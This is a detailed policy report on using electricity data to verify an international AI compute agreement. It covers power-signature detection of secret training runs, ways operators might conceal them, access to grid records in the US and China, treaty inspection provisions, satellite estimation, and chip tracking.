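Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways an operator might disguise training. Most barely affected the detector. The most effective hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a day contains 288 such periods, so the verifier has many chances to detect the run.

The researchers combined the periods by turning each one's result into a factor:

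- factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

Here p is the probability that a site without a large training run would score at least as high. A typical honest period, with p = 0.5, gives a factor of 0.71, while a suspicious one, with p = 0.01, gives a factor of 5. The verifier multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, which would take five suspicious periods in a row.

Against the strongest disguise, this test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It raised a false alarm at 3 of 2,000 simulated honest sites. Watching longer would not have helped much with the remaining 13%, because the evidence against nearly all of those runs wasn't growing.

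Combining the results also reduces false alarms. If a verifier acted on every five-minute period above the 1% threshold, it would get about three false alarms a day at each honest site. With the combined test, the chance of ever raising a false alarm at a site stays below about 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. Across the 99 large AI data centers that Epoch AI has listed, the chance of any false alarm would be at most about 10%. These limits depend on the errors in different periods being independent, which might not be true at a real site.

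In small training tests, effective concealment took 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after further tuning. If the 93% figure applied to the 10²⁶ run, the operator would need nearly twice as much power, or almost six months instead of 90 days. Either would give other detection methods a better chance of finding the run. However, the test model had only 30 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the extra compute needed at frontier scale could be quite different.

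### Simulated power and real data centers

All the detection rates come from simulated power readings. Published measurements give some support to the training simulation, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference simulation themselves and haven't compared it with a real facility. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, honest sites would trigger more false alarms.

Experiments on one chip can't settle this. When the researchers trained a model on a single A100, the training rhythm changed its power draw by only a few watts out of about 370, because the chip never had to wait for others. They plan to test the method on many chips with an external meter.

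Real facilities also contain other equipment that switches on and off in a regular cycle. In a separate test, the researchers simulated five loads that weren't training a model but had a similar power pattern, including a power controller, a repetitive scientific program and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Three classifiers labeled all five as training at least 97% of the time. Better classifiers wouldn't solve this, because no classifier can distinguish two activities that produce the same power readings.

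An alarm therefore justifies asking what the site was doing but doesn't prove a violation. A verifier could reduce false alarms by listing in advance the frequencies at which each site's power use normally fluctuates, as gravitational-wave researchers do for interference from their own instruments. But it would have to check that the operator wasn't running training that made power use fluctuate at one of the listed frequencies.

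The method is less useful where some training is legal. At a site that openly trains small models, the verifier would expect to find a rhythm, so it would need to know how large the run was. That again raises the problem of estimating computation from energy.

### A small run in a large data center

In the main simulations, the secret run used 90% of the AI power behind the meter. The detector also caught every run at shares as low as 20%, but smaller training jobs used the rest of the power in those tests, and their rhythms may have helped trigger the alarm. A separate test with unrelated computing gives better evidence that the classifiers can detect a run that uses half the power.

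A run on 2.2% of Colossus 2 is far outside the tested range. Its 32,500 chips would produce a swing of about 6.8 MW. If the other 1.44 million chips each fluctuated independently by 210 watts, their combined fluctuation would be only about 250 kW, and the run should stand out. If the chips instead fluctuated together in groups of 1,000, the total would be about 8 MW, and the run would be much harder to find. Nobody has published measurements that show which case is more realistic.

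The verifier could avoid this uncertainty by metering individual halls or rows, where the secret run would make up a larger share of the load. The verifier could also take measurements inside the servers. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy using NVIDIA chips' built-in sensors, but accuracy fell to 43–87% for the hardest disguised workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% with a fast probe on a chip's power cables. The sensors are useful only if the operator can't falsify their readings, and the probe requires access to the inside of a server.

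### Batteries and power smoothing

A battery between the chips and the meter can remove the rhythm from the meter's readings. It supplies extra power while the chips compute and recharges while they exchange data, so the site draws constant power. For 10,000 H100s, it would need to supply only about 0.1 kilowatt-hours in each cycle. But its electronics would have to handle a swing of about 2 MW every second, and the repeated charging and discharging would wear the battery out and waste some energy.

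Finding such a battery wouldn't be evidence of secret training, since many ordinary AI sites have them. The IEA expects data centers could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, about a fifth of their projected average load. As batteries become more common, meters on the main supply may show a smooth load at many honest data centers.

A verifier can respond by placing its meter between the battery and the chips. It could also measure the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training run's power swings to cancel them out. Both options work with equipment outside the servers if the battery serves a whole building or row. If each rack has its own battery, the verifier needs a meter inside the rack.

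### Training without a steady rhythm

The detector also depends on the chips working in step, at a frequency within its search range. Some training methods let groups of chips continue without waiting for one another, which weakens the shared rhythm. In one simulation of such a run, two of the three classifiers detected only 47% and 59% of cases, while the third detected all of them. Very long training steps could also make the rhythm too slow for the search range, but they tend to use computing less efficiently, and the verifier could extend the range by using longer frames.

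Reinforcement learning may be a larger gap. A model attempts many tasks, and developers use the results to improve it. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take up much of the computing time between updates. The power draw of such a run could look like ordinary inference for long periods and show a training pattern only during the updates. The simulations don't include this case, so the 96% and 87% detection rates don't apply to it.

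## Who holds the records, and can a foreign verifier obtain them?

Several kinds of organization hold electricity records, and most keep individual customers' data confidential. A government can usually force organizations in its territory to hand records over. A foreign verifier has no such power, so it has to rely on public information, espionage or rights granted by an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten contrast electricity records with satellite images, which a state can collect without permission.

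### Six holders of records

The table shows the usual position in the United States, though the details vary by state.

| Holder | Usually public | Usually confidential | Who can compel disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Prices, total sales | Meter readings, bills, supply contracts | State regulators, courts, investigators with a subpoena |
| Grid operator | Total load, market prices, size of the connection queue | Individual applications, detailed network models | Federal regulators, or state regulators in Texas |
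| Regulator | Decisions, hearings, redacted contracts | Full contracts, information on grid security | Courts, legislatures |
| Statistics agency | Totals by state and industry, output of power plants | Survey answers covered by a confidentiality pledge | Almost nobody, except for statistical work |
| Tax authority | Some tax breaks for data centers | Tax returns | Courts, in limited cases |
| Data center company | Reports to investors and the public | Site meter readings, chip inventories, computing logs | Regulators, courts, Congress |

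Statistics agencies may have the best overview, but they are often the least free to share their data. Under US law, an official who discloses data collected under a statistical confidentiality pledge can go to prison for up to five years. If the EIA made that pledge in its planned data center survey, it could not give companies' answers to treaty inspectors unless the companies consented or Congress changed the law. Companies can also challenge a survey in court, as cryptocurrency miners did.

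Tax records can identify some data centers, because many US states exempt data center equipment from sales tax and a company has to identify its site to claim the exemption. A secret project could stay out of these records by paying the tax.

### Nondisclosure agreements and grid secrecy

Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a new data center. Until the developer announces the project, the officials may be unable to name the company or say how much power it wants. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, reported in 2025 that most Virginia localities with existing or planned data centers had signed such agreements.

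Secrecy can continue after a site opens. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from obtaining figures on Google's water use, which the city considered a trade secret. It dropped the case and released the figures 13 months later.

A nondisclosure agreement doesn't normally override a subpoena or a regulator's order, so it is a bigger obstacle for the public and foreign analysts than for the US government. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would void any contract that prevented people from reporting violations, and its protections would cover suppliers and public officials. A utility engineer who had promised to keep a customer's identity secret could then lawfully report that a supposed warehouse was drawing 60 MW.

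Federal rules also protect detailed information about the grid. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, FERC restricted access to documents that could help someone plan an attack on energy infrastructure. These include the models that engineers use to calculate power flows, which a verifier could use to look for unexplained loads. Outsiders can apply for access, but they must explain why they need the information and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The restriction doesn't cover the general location of a power line or substation, which anyone can see in satellite images.

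Even totals may be unavailable if one customer accounts for too large a share. Some American regulators apply a "15/15 rule", under which a utility can release a total only if it covers at least 15 customers and none accounts for more than 15% of it. Suppose a district uses 300 MW, including 60 MW at a hidden data center. The site's share is 20%, so the utility would have to withhold the total. If the utility had published the district's total every year until then, an analyst might still learn something from its absence.

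### How far meter privacy protects a company

The leading American case on smart meters is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2018. Naperville, Illinois, owns its electric utility. It had installed meters that recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes, and it kept the data for up to three years. A residents' group argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

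The court agreed that collecting the readings was a search, because they could reveal what people were doing at home. But it found the search reasonable, since the city was using the data to run its grid rather than to investigate crimes. The court warned that its conclusion might change if the city took readings more often or made them easier for officials outside the utility to obtain. Giving the data to treaty inspectors would raise the concern about outside access.

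The ruling relies heavily on the privacy of the home, so it offers a data center much less protection. Companies also have Fourth Amendment rights. Safety inspectors, for example, generally need a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner refuses, but they can get one under a general inspection plan without evidence that the company broke the law.

Records held by a private utility may have even less protection. In *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012), another appeals court ordered an Alaskan electricity cooperative to give drug investigators the power records of three homes. The investigators had only an administrative subpoena, which a government agency can issue without a judge. If homeowners could not keep those records private, a company running a 60 MW warehouse would probably struggle to.

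Privacy law is therefore unlikely to stop the US government from checking a suspicious commercial load. Trade secrecy may be a greater concern, because detailed power readings could show a competitor how busy a data center is.

### What outsiders can learn about China

A verifier investigating a rival state can't ask that state's courts for a subpoena. China's state-owned grid companies publish only what the government allows.

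Since 2021, Chinese authorities have made several kinds of data harder for foreigners to obtain.

- **September 2021:** The Data Security Law took effect. Organizations now need official approval to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. Rules that began the same day list energy among the industries with critical information systems.
- **Late 2021:** Ship-tracking companies lost most of the signals they had received from stations on the Chinese coast. Analysts use these signals to follow coal and gas deliveries, among other things.
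- **2023:** CNKI, China's main academic database, restricted foreign access to some of its collections. A revised counterespionage law extended to any documents and data related to national security. Police also questioned or raided the Chinese offices of several foreign consulting and research firms.
- **August 2023:** The statistics bureau stopped publishing youth unemployment after it reached a record high. Publication resumed five months later with a new method that excluded students.

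These limits mostly concern business and economic information. China still publishes national electricity use every month, but those totals are too broad to reveal a hidden site. The counterespionage law may matter more, because a local researcher who collected substation records for a foreign client could now be prosecuted.

Outsiders can still use satellite images, the accounts of listed companies, equipment tenders and other countries' export records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects public information to help check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency's software searches for news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility, and analysts check the results. Krawec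 thinks independent researchers could soon build a similar database for AI, because they wouldn't need any government's permission. Adding tenders and planning notices for large substations would make it more useful for finding hidden data centers.

### Spying on a grid operator

Wasil and colleagues mention espionage as a source of grid data. It could give a verifier individual customers' records, which satellites can't supply, but it has two serious drawbacks.

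First, the evidence would be hard to use. Proving that a stolen customer list is genuine could expose the source, whereas a government can show other countries a satellite image without revealing much about how it got the picture. The accused state could also simply call the list a forgery. Baker and colleagues likewise say that one disadvantage of national intelligence is that third parties have difficulty confirming it. Stolen records may therefore be most useful for helping a verifier decide where to look for evidence it can share.

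The second drawback is the risk of escalation. Someone who secretly enters a grid company's network to read its records may look the same as someone preparing a blackout. In February 2024, US agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of American energy, water and transport organizations to be able to disrupt those services in a future crisis. China denied involvement. An American intrusion into a Chinese grid operator would probably cause the same alarm, even if its only purpose was to check an AI agreement.

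Hacking in to read the records could also undermine the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could start building trust with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids and other critical infrastructure. A government that discovered the intrusion might not believe that the intruder only meant to read records, which would not be an attack.

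### What existing proposals would require

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a register of chips, not of electrical loads. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to report the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could measure power use at these declared sites. At other sites, Scher and colleagues propose inspecting any place with unusually high power use, which they suggest could mean visiting every aluminum smelter.

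Baker and colleagues would use power meters only inside declared data centers. They argue that verifiers can account for AI computing less intrusively than for some other resources, such as electricity, partly because electricity has many other uses. A national register of large loads, for example, would include weapons factories and military bases that have nothing to do with AI.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) would use grid data to check whether a state had left data centers out of its declaration. They warn that a detailed description of a grid is strategically valuable. Scher and colleagues seem less worried, writing that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other intelligence.

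Both views can be right, because some data are more sensitive than others. A factory's annual electricity use reveals little to an enemy, but a complete network model could show which substations to destroy. States have accepted similar risks before. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

### Provisions for large loads

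An agreement could add four provisions on electricity to these proposals.

Each state would keep a **register of large loads** that lists every electricity user above a certain size, such as 10 MW (enough for 5,000 to 6,700 H100s), with its location, business, normal load and any generators of its own. The register should also include users that never take power from the grid.

Grid operators would give an inspectorate the relevant customers' meter readings. The confidentiality rules would need careful drafting. The IAEA must protect commercial and industrial secrets it learns during inspections, but the draft treaty's technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China. A smaller country might refuse to provide a map of its grid on those terms.

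If the verifier used its own meters, inspectors would install and seal them. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to do the same with security cameras inside data centers, and the IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide. The IAEA also has instruments that estimate a research reactor's power from the temperature and flow of its cooling water, so it doesn't have to rely on the operator's figure. A verifier's meter would measure only the power in the cables it was attached to, so inspectors would have to check the site for other power supplies.

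**Inspection of unexplained loads.** The draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) a year in each country. In the earlier screening example, the meter test alone left 252 sites, which would take over 12 years to inspect at that rate. Adding a satellite test reduced this to 14, which could be inspected within a year. If China's 45 million tonnes of smelting capacity were split into 500,000-tonne smelters, inspecting all 90 would take four and a half years. Routine visits that don't count toward the limit of 20 would be more practical.

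The draft's approval procedure could be a larger obstacle. A country has to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council has agreed by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

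### Why a suspect's own records aren't enough

As with national statistics, a government hiding a data center could falsify its generation figures and customer records so that they agree. A verifier that compared only those two sources could then miss the data center.

An independent measurement makes the records harder to falsify. Suppose a verifier's own meter shows that a substation supplies an average of 300 MW. The utility's customer records add up to 234 MW, and the local wires lose about 6 MW, which leaves 60 MW unexplained. The government could close the gap by raising every customer's recorded use by 26%, but then inspectors could expose the fraud by reading almost any customer's meter. If it instead added all 60 MW to one factory's record, inspectors would have to check that particular factory to find the fraud. They could start with customers whose recorded use seemed too high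 for their business.

A verifier couldn't meter every substation in a country as large as China, but it could meter some chosen at random and others where satellite images showed unexplained power lines or cooling equipment. Where the grid crosses a border, the neighboring country's meters provide another independent check.

Outside measurements can contradict a state's declaration, as they did in North Korea. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The agency's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed two suspected waste sites that it had not declared. When the IAEA demanded access to the sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency still could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had, but it knew the declaration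 was unreliable.

Krawec explains that the IAEA routinely compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and what the agency learns from public sources and other governments. An AI inspectorate could check electricity records the same way. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can also make refusal to cooperate itself a violation, so a state would still face some consequences if it withheld its records.

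Harack and colleagues suggest a way to compare records without revealing them. The inspected state would enter its description of the grid into a secure computer that both sides trusted, and the verifier would enter its own estimates from satellites and other intelligence. The computer would output only the answers to questions both sides had agreed on, such as whether the description and the estimates differed on any load above 50 MW.

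Even these answers could reveal secrets. The verifier might gradually locate all the large loads by changing its estimates and repeating the question. The inspected state might also learn how much the verifier already knew. Limiting the number of questions would reduce the first risk. Harack and colleagues think the idea is promising but needs more study.

They also describe a simpler tool, the cryptographic commitment, for other kinds of data. A computer turns a file into a short code that doesn't reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed the file. A grid operator could publish such a code each day for every large customer's meter readings. If inspectors later suspected a site, they could request its readings and check whether anyone had altered them since the code was published.

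A commitment can't show that the original readings were true. If one of 5,000 records is false and inspectors examine 100 at random, they have a 2% chance of choosing it. The method's main benefit is that the government would have to falsify a record before it knew which sites the verifier would investigate.

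## How much does electricity data add to other evidence?

A verifier that can't get a grid company's records, or doesn't trust them, can still use satellite images, building permits and chip sales. Outside researchers already find and measure large data centers this way. These sources are weak at measuring how much power a known building uses and at identifying a data center that looks like an ordinary building from above, so electricity data adds the most in those cases. It adds much less when a project is split among small sites.

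### Finding data centers without a meter

Epoch AI's catalog of AI data centers is the best public test of what outsiders can find. Its analysts start with news reports, company announcements, social media posts and other databases, then search satellite images for the site. For example, Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. Satellite images showed a large area of freshly cleared land, and the buildings on it matched an Amazon data center that the analysts had identified in Indiana.

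The analysts distinguish data centers from warehouses and factories by looking for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. An air quality permit usually lists the number and capacity of the backup generators. Their combined capacity often equals the site's peak load, although the largest sites increasingly have less backup.

The analysts then convert the cooling equipment into power:

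- IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. The true capacity can be from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The errors were smaller where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, as its model gave 77% to 118% of that figure. This is a somewhat generous test, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same figures.

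Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model's first estimate was 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some buildings also have no obvious cooling equipment outside, including Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips.

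Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team relies on cooling because it often has little information about power. A meter reading would make the cooling analysis unnecessary. The Federation of American Scientists reports a related criticism by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about a site's power consumption or the number and type of its chips. The federation replies that images are still good enough to roughly estimate capacity and check what companies announce. It found differences between the announcements and the activity on the ground in both of its case studies, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates.

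### How much has Epoch AI found?

TechSpot and 404 Media disagree about the catalog's coverage. TechSpot reports that obscure, undiscovered sites account for roughly 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers have delivered. 404 Media, which TechSpot used as a source, quotes Epoch AI as saying that 15% is the share the catalog covers.

404 Media is right. When Epoch AI introduced the catalog in November 2025, it listed 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e. Roughly 15 million had been delivered worldwide, so about 85% was outside the catalog. Epoch AI had raised the coverage to 44%, with 86 sites, by September 2026, and the 46% given earlier is its figure for December 3. Koopmanschap and Barten use the older figure of 15%.

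Even the current figure isn't a detection rate, because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The sites in the catalog were also easy to find, because most of their owners had announced them or applied for permits. The catalog's growth from 13 to 99 sites in about a year shows what a small team can do with public sources, but it is little evidence of how well the same team could find the sites of a government that published nothing.

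### A Chinese test case

Huawei's data center at Horinger is a harder test because fewer documents are available. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) divides the campus into three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power. The figure given earlier was 170 MW, presumably because one of the four buildings hadn't opened yet.

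Cottier and Bye also had to work out which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored ghosts around them, which meant they were turning. The fourth building showed no sign of activity, and a public document implied that it was finished but not operating in September 2026.

No image showed the chips, so Cottier and Bye estimated what was installed from Huawei's sales over time, assuming that Huawei installed chips about four months after selling them. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B in the three working buildings, equivalent to the 81,000 H100e mentioned earlier, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They also checked the chip count against Huawei's total sales. The site would have used about 11% of all 910C chips sold by March 2026, which is plausible but doesn't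 confirm the estimate.

With a utility's records, an analyst would have known within a day which buildings were running and how much power they drew. That would have narrowed the range of 36,000 to 141,000, but not to a single number, because the type of chip would still have been uncertain.

Horinger was never secret, and Huawei's own documents describe the servers there. The case shows that outsiders can roughly measure a large Chinese site once they know about it. It does not show that they could have found the site without any documents, although its scale would have helped. Villages were demolished to make room for the data centers, and the demolition is visible in satellite images.

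### Where satellite images stop helping

Joshua Clymer's image classifier, described earlier, missed all four data centers below 10 MW in its sample. A classifier that finds half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. A verifier would also need to know how often the classifier flags ordinary buildings by mistake.

The physical explanation for the misses is more convincing than the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. At 1 MW, a data center typically uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 0.1 MW, the cluster fits in a 12-meter container, with cooling units that resemble the packaged air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings.

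Electricity records, like images, become less useful as sites get smaller, since a 1 MW load is as common as the chillers that go with it. So they don't make up for what images miss at small sites. They help more with a large site whose cooling equipment is hard to recognize, such as one with Amazon's design.

Sensors on the ground could help at a suspected site of any size by picking up noise, electromagnetic emissions, or vibration from compressors and fans. They might even reveal an underground data center. But they have to be close to the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for sites.

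### Combining the signs

The standard way to combine evidence is to start with the odds that a site is hidden and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each sign:

- likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the sign at a hidden site ÷ chance of seeing it at an ordinary site
- final odds = starting odds × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio

Imagine a verifier is looking at a supposed furniture warehouse. Before it has any evidence, it puts the odds that the building is a hidden data center at 1 to 10,000. It then learns that the warehouse draws an unexplained 20 MW, that it has far more cooling equipment than furniture needs, and that its owner also controls a trading company that can't account for 12,000 H100s. The percentages in the table are invented for illustration.

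| Evidence | Chance if hidden | Chance if ordinary | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Unexplained load | 90% | 1% | 90 | 1 to 111 | 0.9% |
| Cooling equipment | 80% | 4% | 20 | 1 to 5.6 | 15% |
| Missing chips | 30% | 0.3% | 100 | 18 to 1 | 95% |

Without the electricity record, the other two signs would give odds of only 1 to 5, or a probability of 17%, which is enough to justify watching the building. With the unexplained load added, inspectors should visit it immediately.

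The missing chips raise the starting odds so much here because they can be traced to this particular owner. If the verifier knew only that 12,000 chips were missing somewhere in the country, it would have reason to expect a hidden site, but no reason to suspect this warehouse more than any other. The starting odds would rise a little for every building on the list.

The calculation also assumes that the two signs are independent, but cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have both a large load and large coolers. If 40% of ordinary buildings with a 20 MW load also have large coolers, the likelihood ratio for the cooling equipment falls from 20 to 2. The final odds then fall from 18:1 to 1.8:1, a probability of 64%.

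### When one act of concealment removes two signs

Suppose instead that the trail of missing chips leads to a large factory, where the verifier finds neither an unexplained load nor unusual cooling equipment. The chips alone raise the odds of hidden AI compute there from 1:10,000 to 1:100. The absence of the other signs should lower the odds again, but the size of the drop depends on why they are absent.

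If the two signs are missing independently, a hidden site would lack both only 2% of the time (10% × 20%), compared with 95% for an ordinary site. The odds would fall by a factor of 47, to about 1 to 4,750, and the verifier would probably remove the factory from its list.

But a factory with a heavy load and its own cooling equipment can mask both signs. If the verifier thinks that half of all hidden projects would use such a host, the chance that a hidden site shows neither sign rises from 2% to 51%. Finding neither sign then lowers the odds of a hidden site from 1:100 to only about 1:186, which is 25 times higher than under the independent calculation. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the host can't mask, such as the factory's output per unit of electricity, or the chips themselves.

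On-site generation is less of a problem in this respect, because it hides the load from the utility but not the cooling equipment.

### What finding nothing is worth

The same arithmetic applies to a search of a whole country. Suppose a verifier believes there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden 60 MW data center. Suppose also that the search would find such a site 70% of the time and that inspectors rule out all the false leads. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the site exists falls to 7%. For a 6 MW site that the search would find only 10% of the time, the chance falls only from 20% to 18%.

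Splitting a project into small sites doesn't necessarily protect it, though, because each site gives the verifier another chance to detect the project. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. If the verifier had an independent 10% chance of finding each site, it would find at least one 88% of the time, and an unsuccessful search would reduce its suspicion from 20% to 3%. But the same people would probably design all 20 sites, so a disguise that worked at one would likely work at most of the others. In the extreme case, the verifier would have a 10% chance of finding all the sites and a 90% chance of finding none, and an unsuccessful search would only reduce its suspicion to 18%.

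### Estimates of a secret Chinese project

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, recommends a plan called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group estimates, with an 80% confidence interval, that China could covertly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, as of the start of the deal, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the United States' side of the plan are carried out competently.

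The median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. One branch of the scenario has a smaller secret project of about 500,000 H100e, when the world has about 200 million. The group says its members had different intuitions about these numbers and that more research could considerably improve the estimates.

A project with 500,000 H100e would have six times as much compute as Horinger. At Horinger's efficiency, it would need 1.3 to 1.5 GW at the meter. With the chips that Epoch AI expects Google to be using in Omaha in 2028, it would need less than 300 MW. Either load would be obvious at one site but hard to see in China's national statistics. The project could also be split across a hundred sites of 5,000 H100e each.

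Electricity plays a limited part in Plan A's search for existing chips because it helps with the sites that are easiest to find anyway. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, most chips are in data centers that use as much electricity as entire power plants produce, which makes those sites hard to hide. Investigators would trace the remaining chips, which are harder to find, through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. The AI Futures Project expects the search to locate 98.5% of existing chips.

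That 98.5% looks optimistic compared with what outsiders have managed so far. Epoch AI couldn't trace 4.5 million chips to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners. Governments should do better because they could demand records that Epoch AI can't see, but nobody has tested how much better.

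Some objections to Plan A also matter for electricity data. In the online discussion of the scenario, one reader argued that limits on giant clusters won't be enough if researchers publish a much more efficient way to train AI, because modest hardware might then be sufficient. The group behind Plan A replied that the plan already slows research on algorithms and lets computing power grow instead, partly because a secret project can copy ideas more easily than it can acquire chips. Another participant doubted that the deal would stay stable after such a discovery, since the American and Chinese governments would both know the method and could both run secret projects.

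The danger of a hidden cluster also depends on how much compute everyone else has. In the scenario, 500,000 H100e is only 0.25% of the world's total, so a secret project would progress slowly compared with the declared ones. Under a treaty that shut down most AI computing, a much smaller cluster could put its owner ahead. Electricity records would help least under such a treaty, because small clusters are the hardest to detect from their power use.

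### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for secret data centers, partly because they doubt that electricity data would reveal a 6 MW site. They also estimate that a state could accept a 30% increase in cost from spreading a training run over 20 sites, and that it could put the chips in ordinary data centers that already have enough power. When they wrote, around 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 MW. They expect that a state could also hide the extra cooling equipment that AI chips need.

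A second argument is that most data centers have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of the industry's power went to other computing in 2024. An agreement that required countries to report every data center above 5 MW would cover many irrelevant sites, including some that run governments' classified networks. Inspectors who got inside would still look for AI chips.

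Chips also come from very few places. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten write that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Tracking each chip from the factory works in principle for clusters of any size, whereas searching for buildings fails as clusters get smaller.

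However, chip tracking starts too late to cover the millions of chips already sold. Owners may have resold, scrapped or smuggled some of them, and old sales records may not show which. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power unless it requires something like a "know your customer" scheme, in which sellers must check who their buyers are. To find existing chips, a verifier still has to search for the buildings that house them. If tracking of new chips worked perfectly, this search would only be necessary once, when the agreement began.

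Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement would benefit from both methods, and the two complement each other. A chip count can show that chips are missing but not where they are. Electricity data can help find them by locating unexplained loads, although such a load doesn't prove that chips are present. Verifiers can also use the number of missing chips to estimate the size of load to look for. For example, 20,000 missing H100s would draw a total of 30 to 40 MW at the meter, at one site or several. If inspectors then found 12,000 of them in the furniture warehouse, they would know to keep looking for another 12 to 16 MW.
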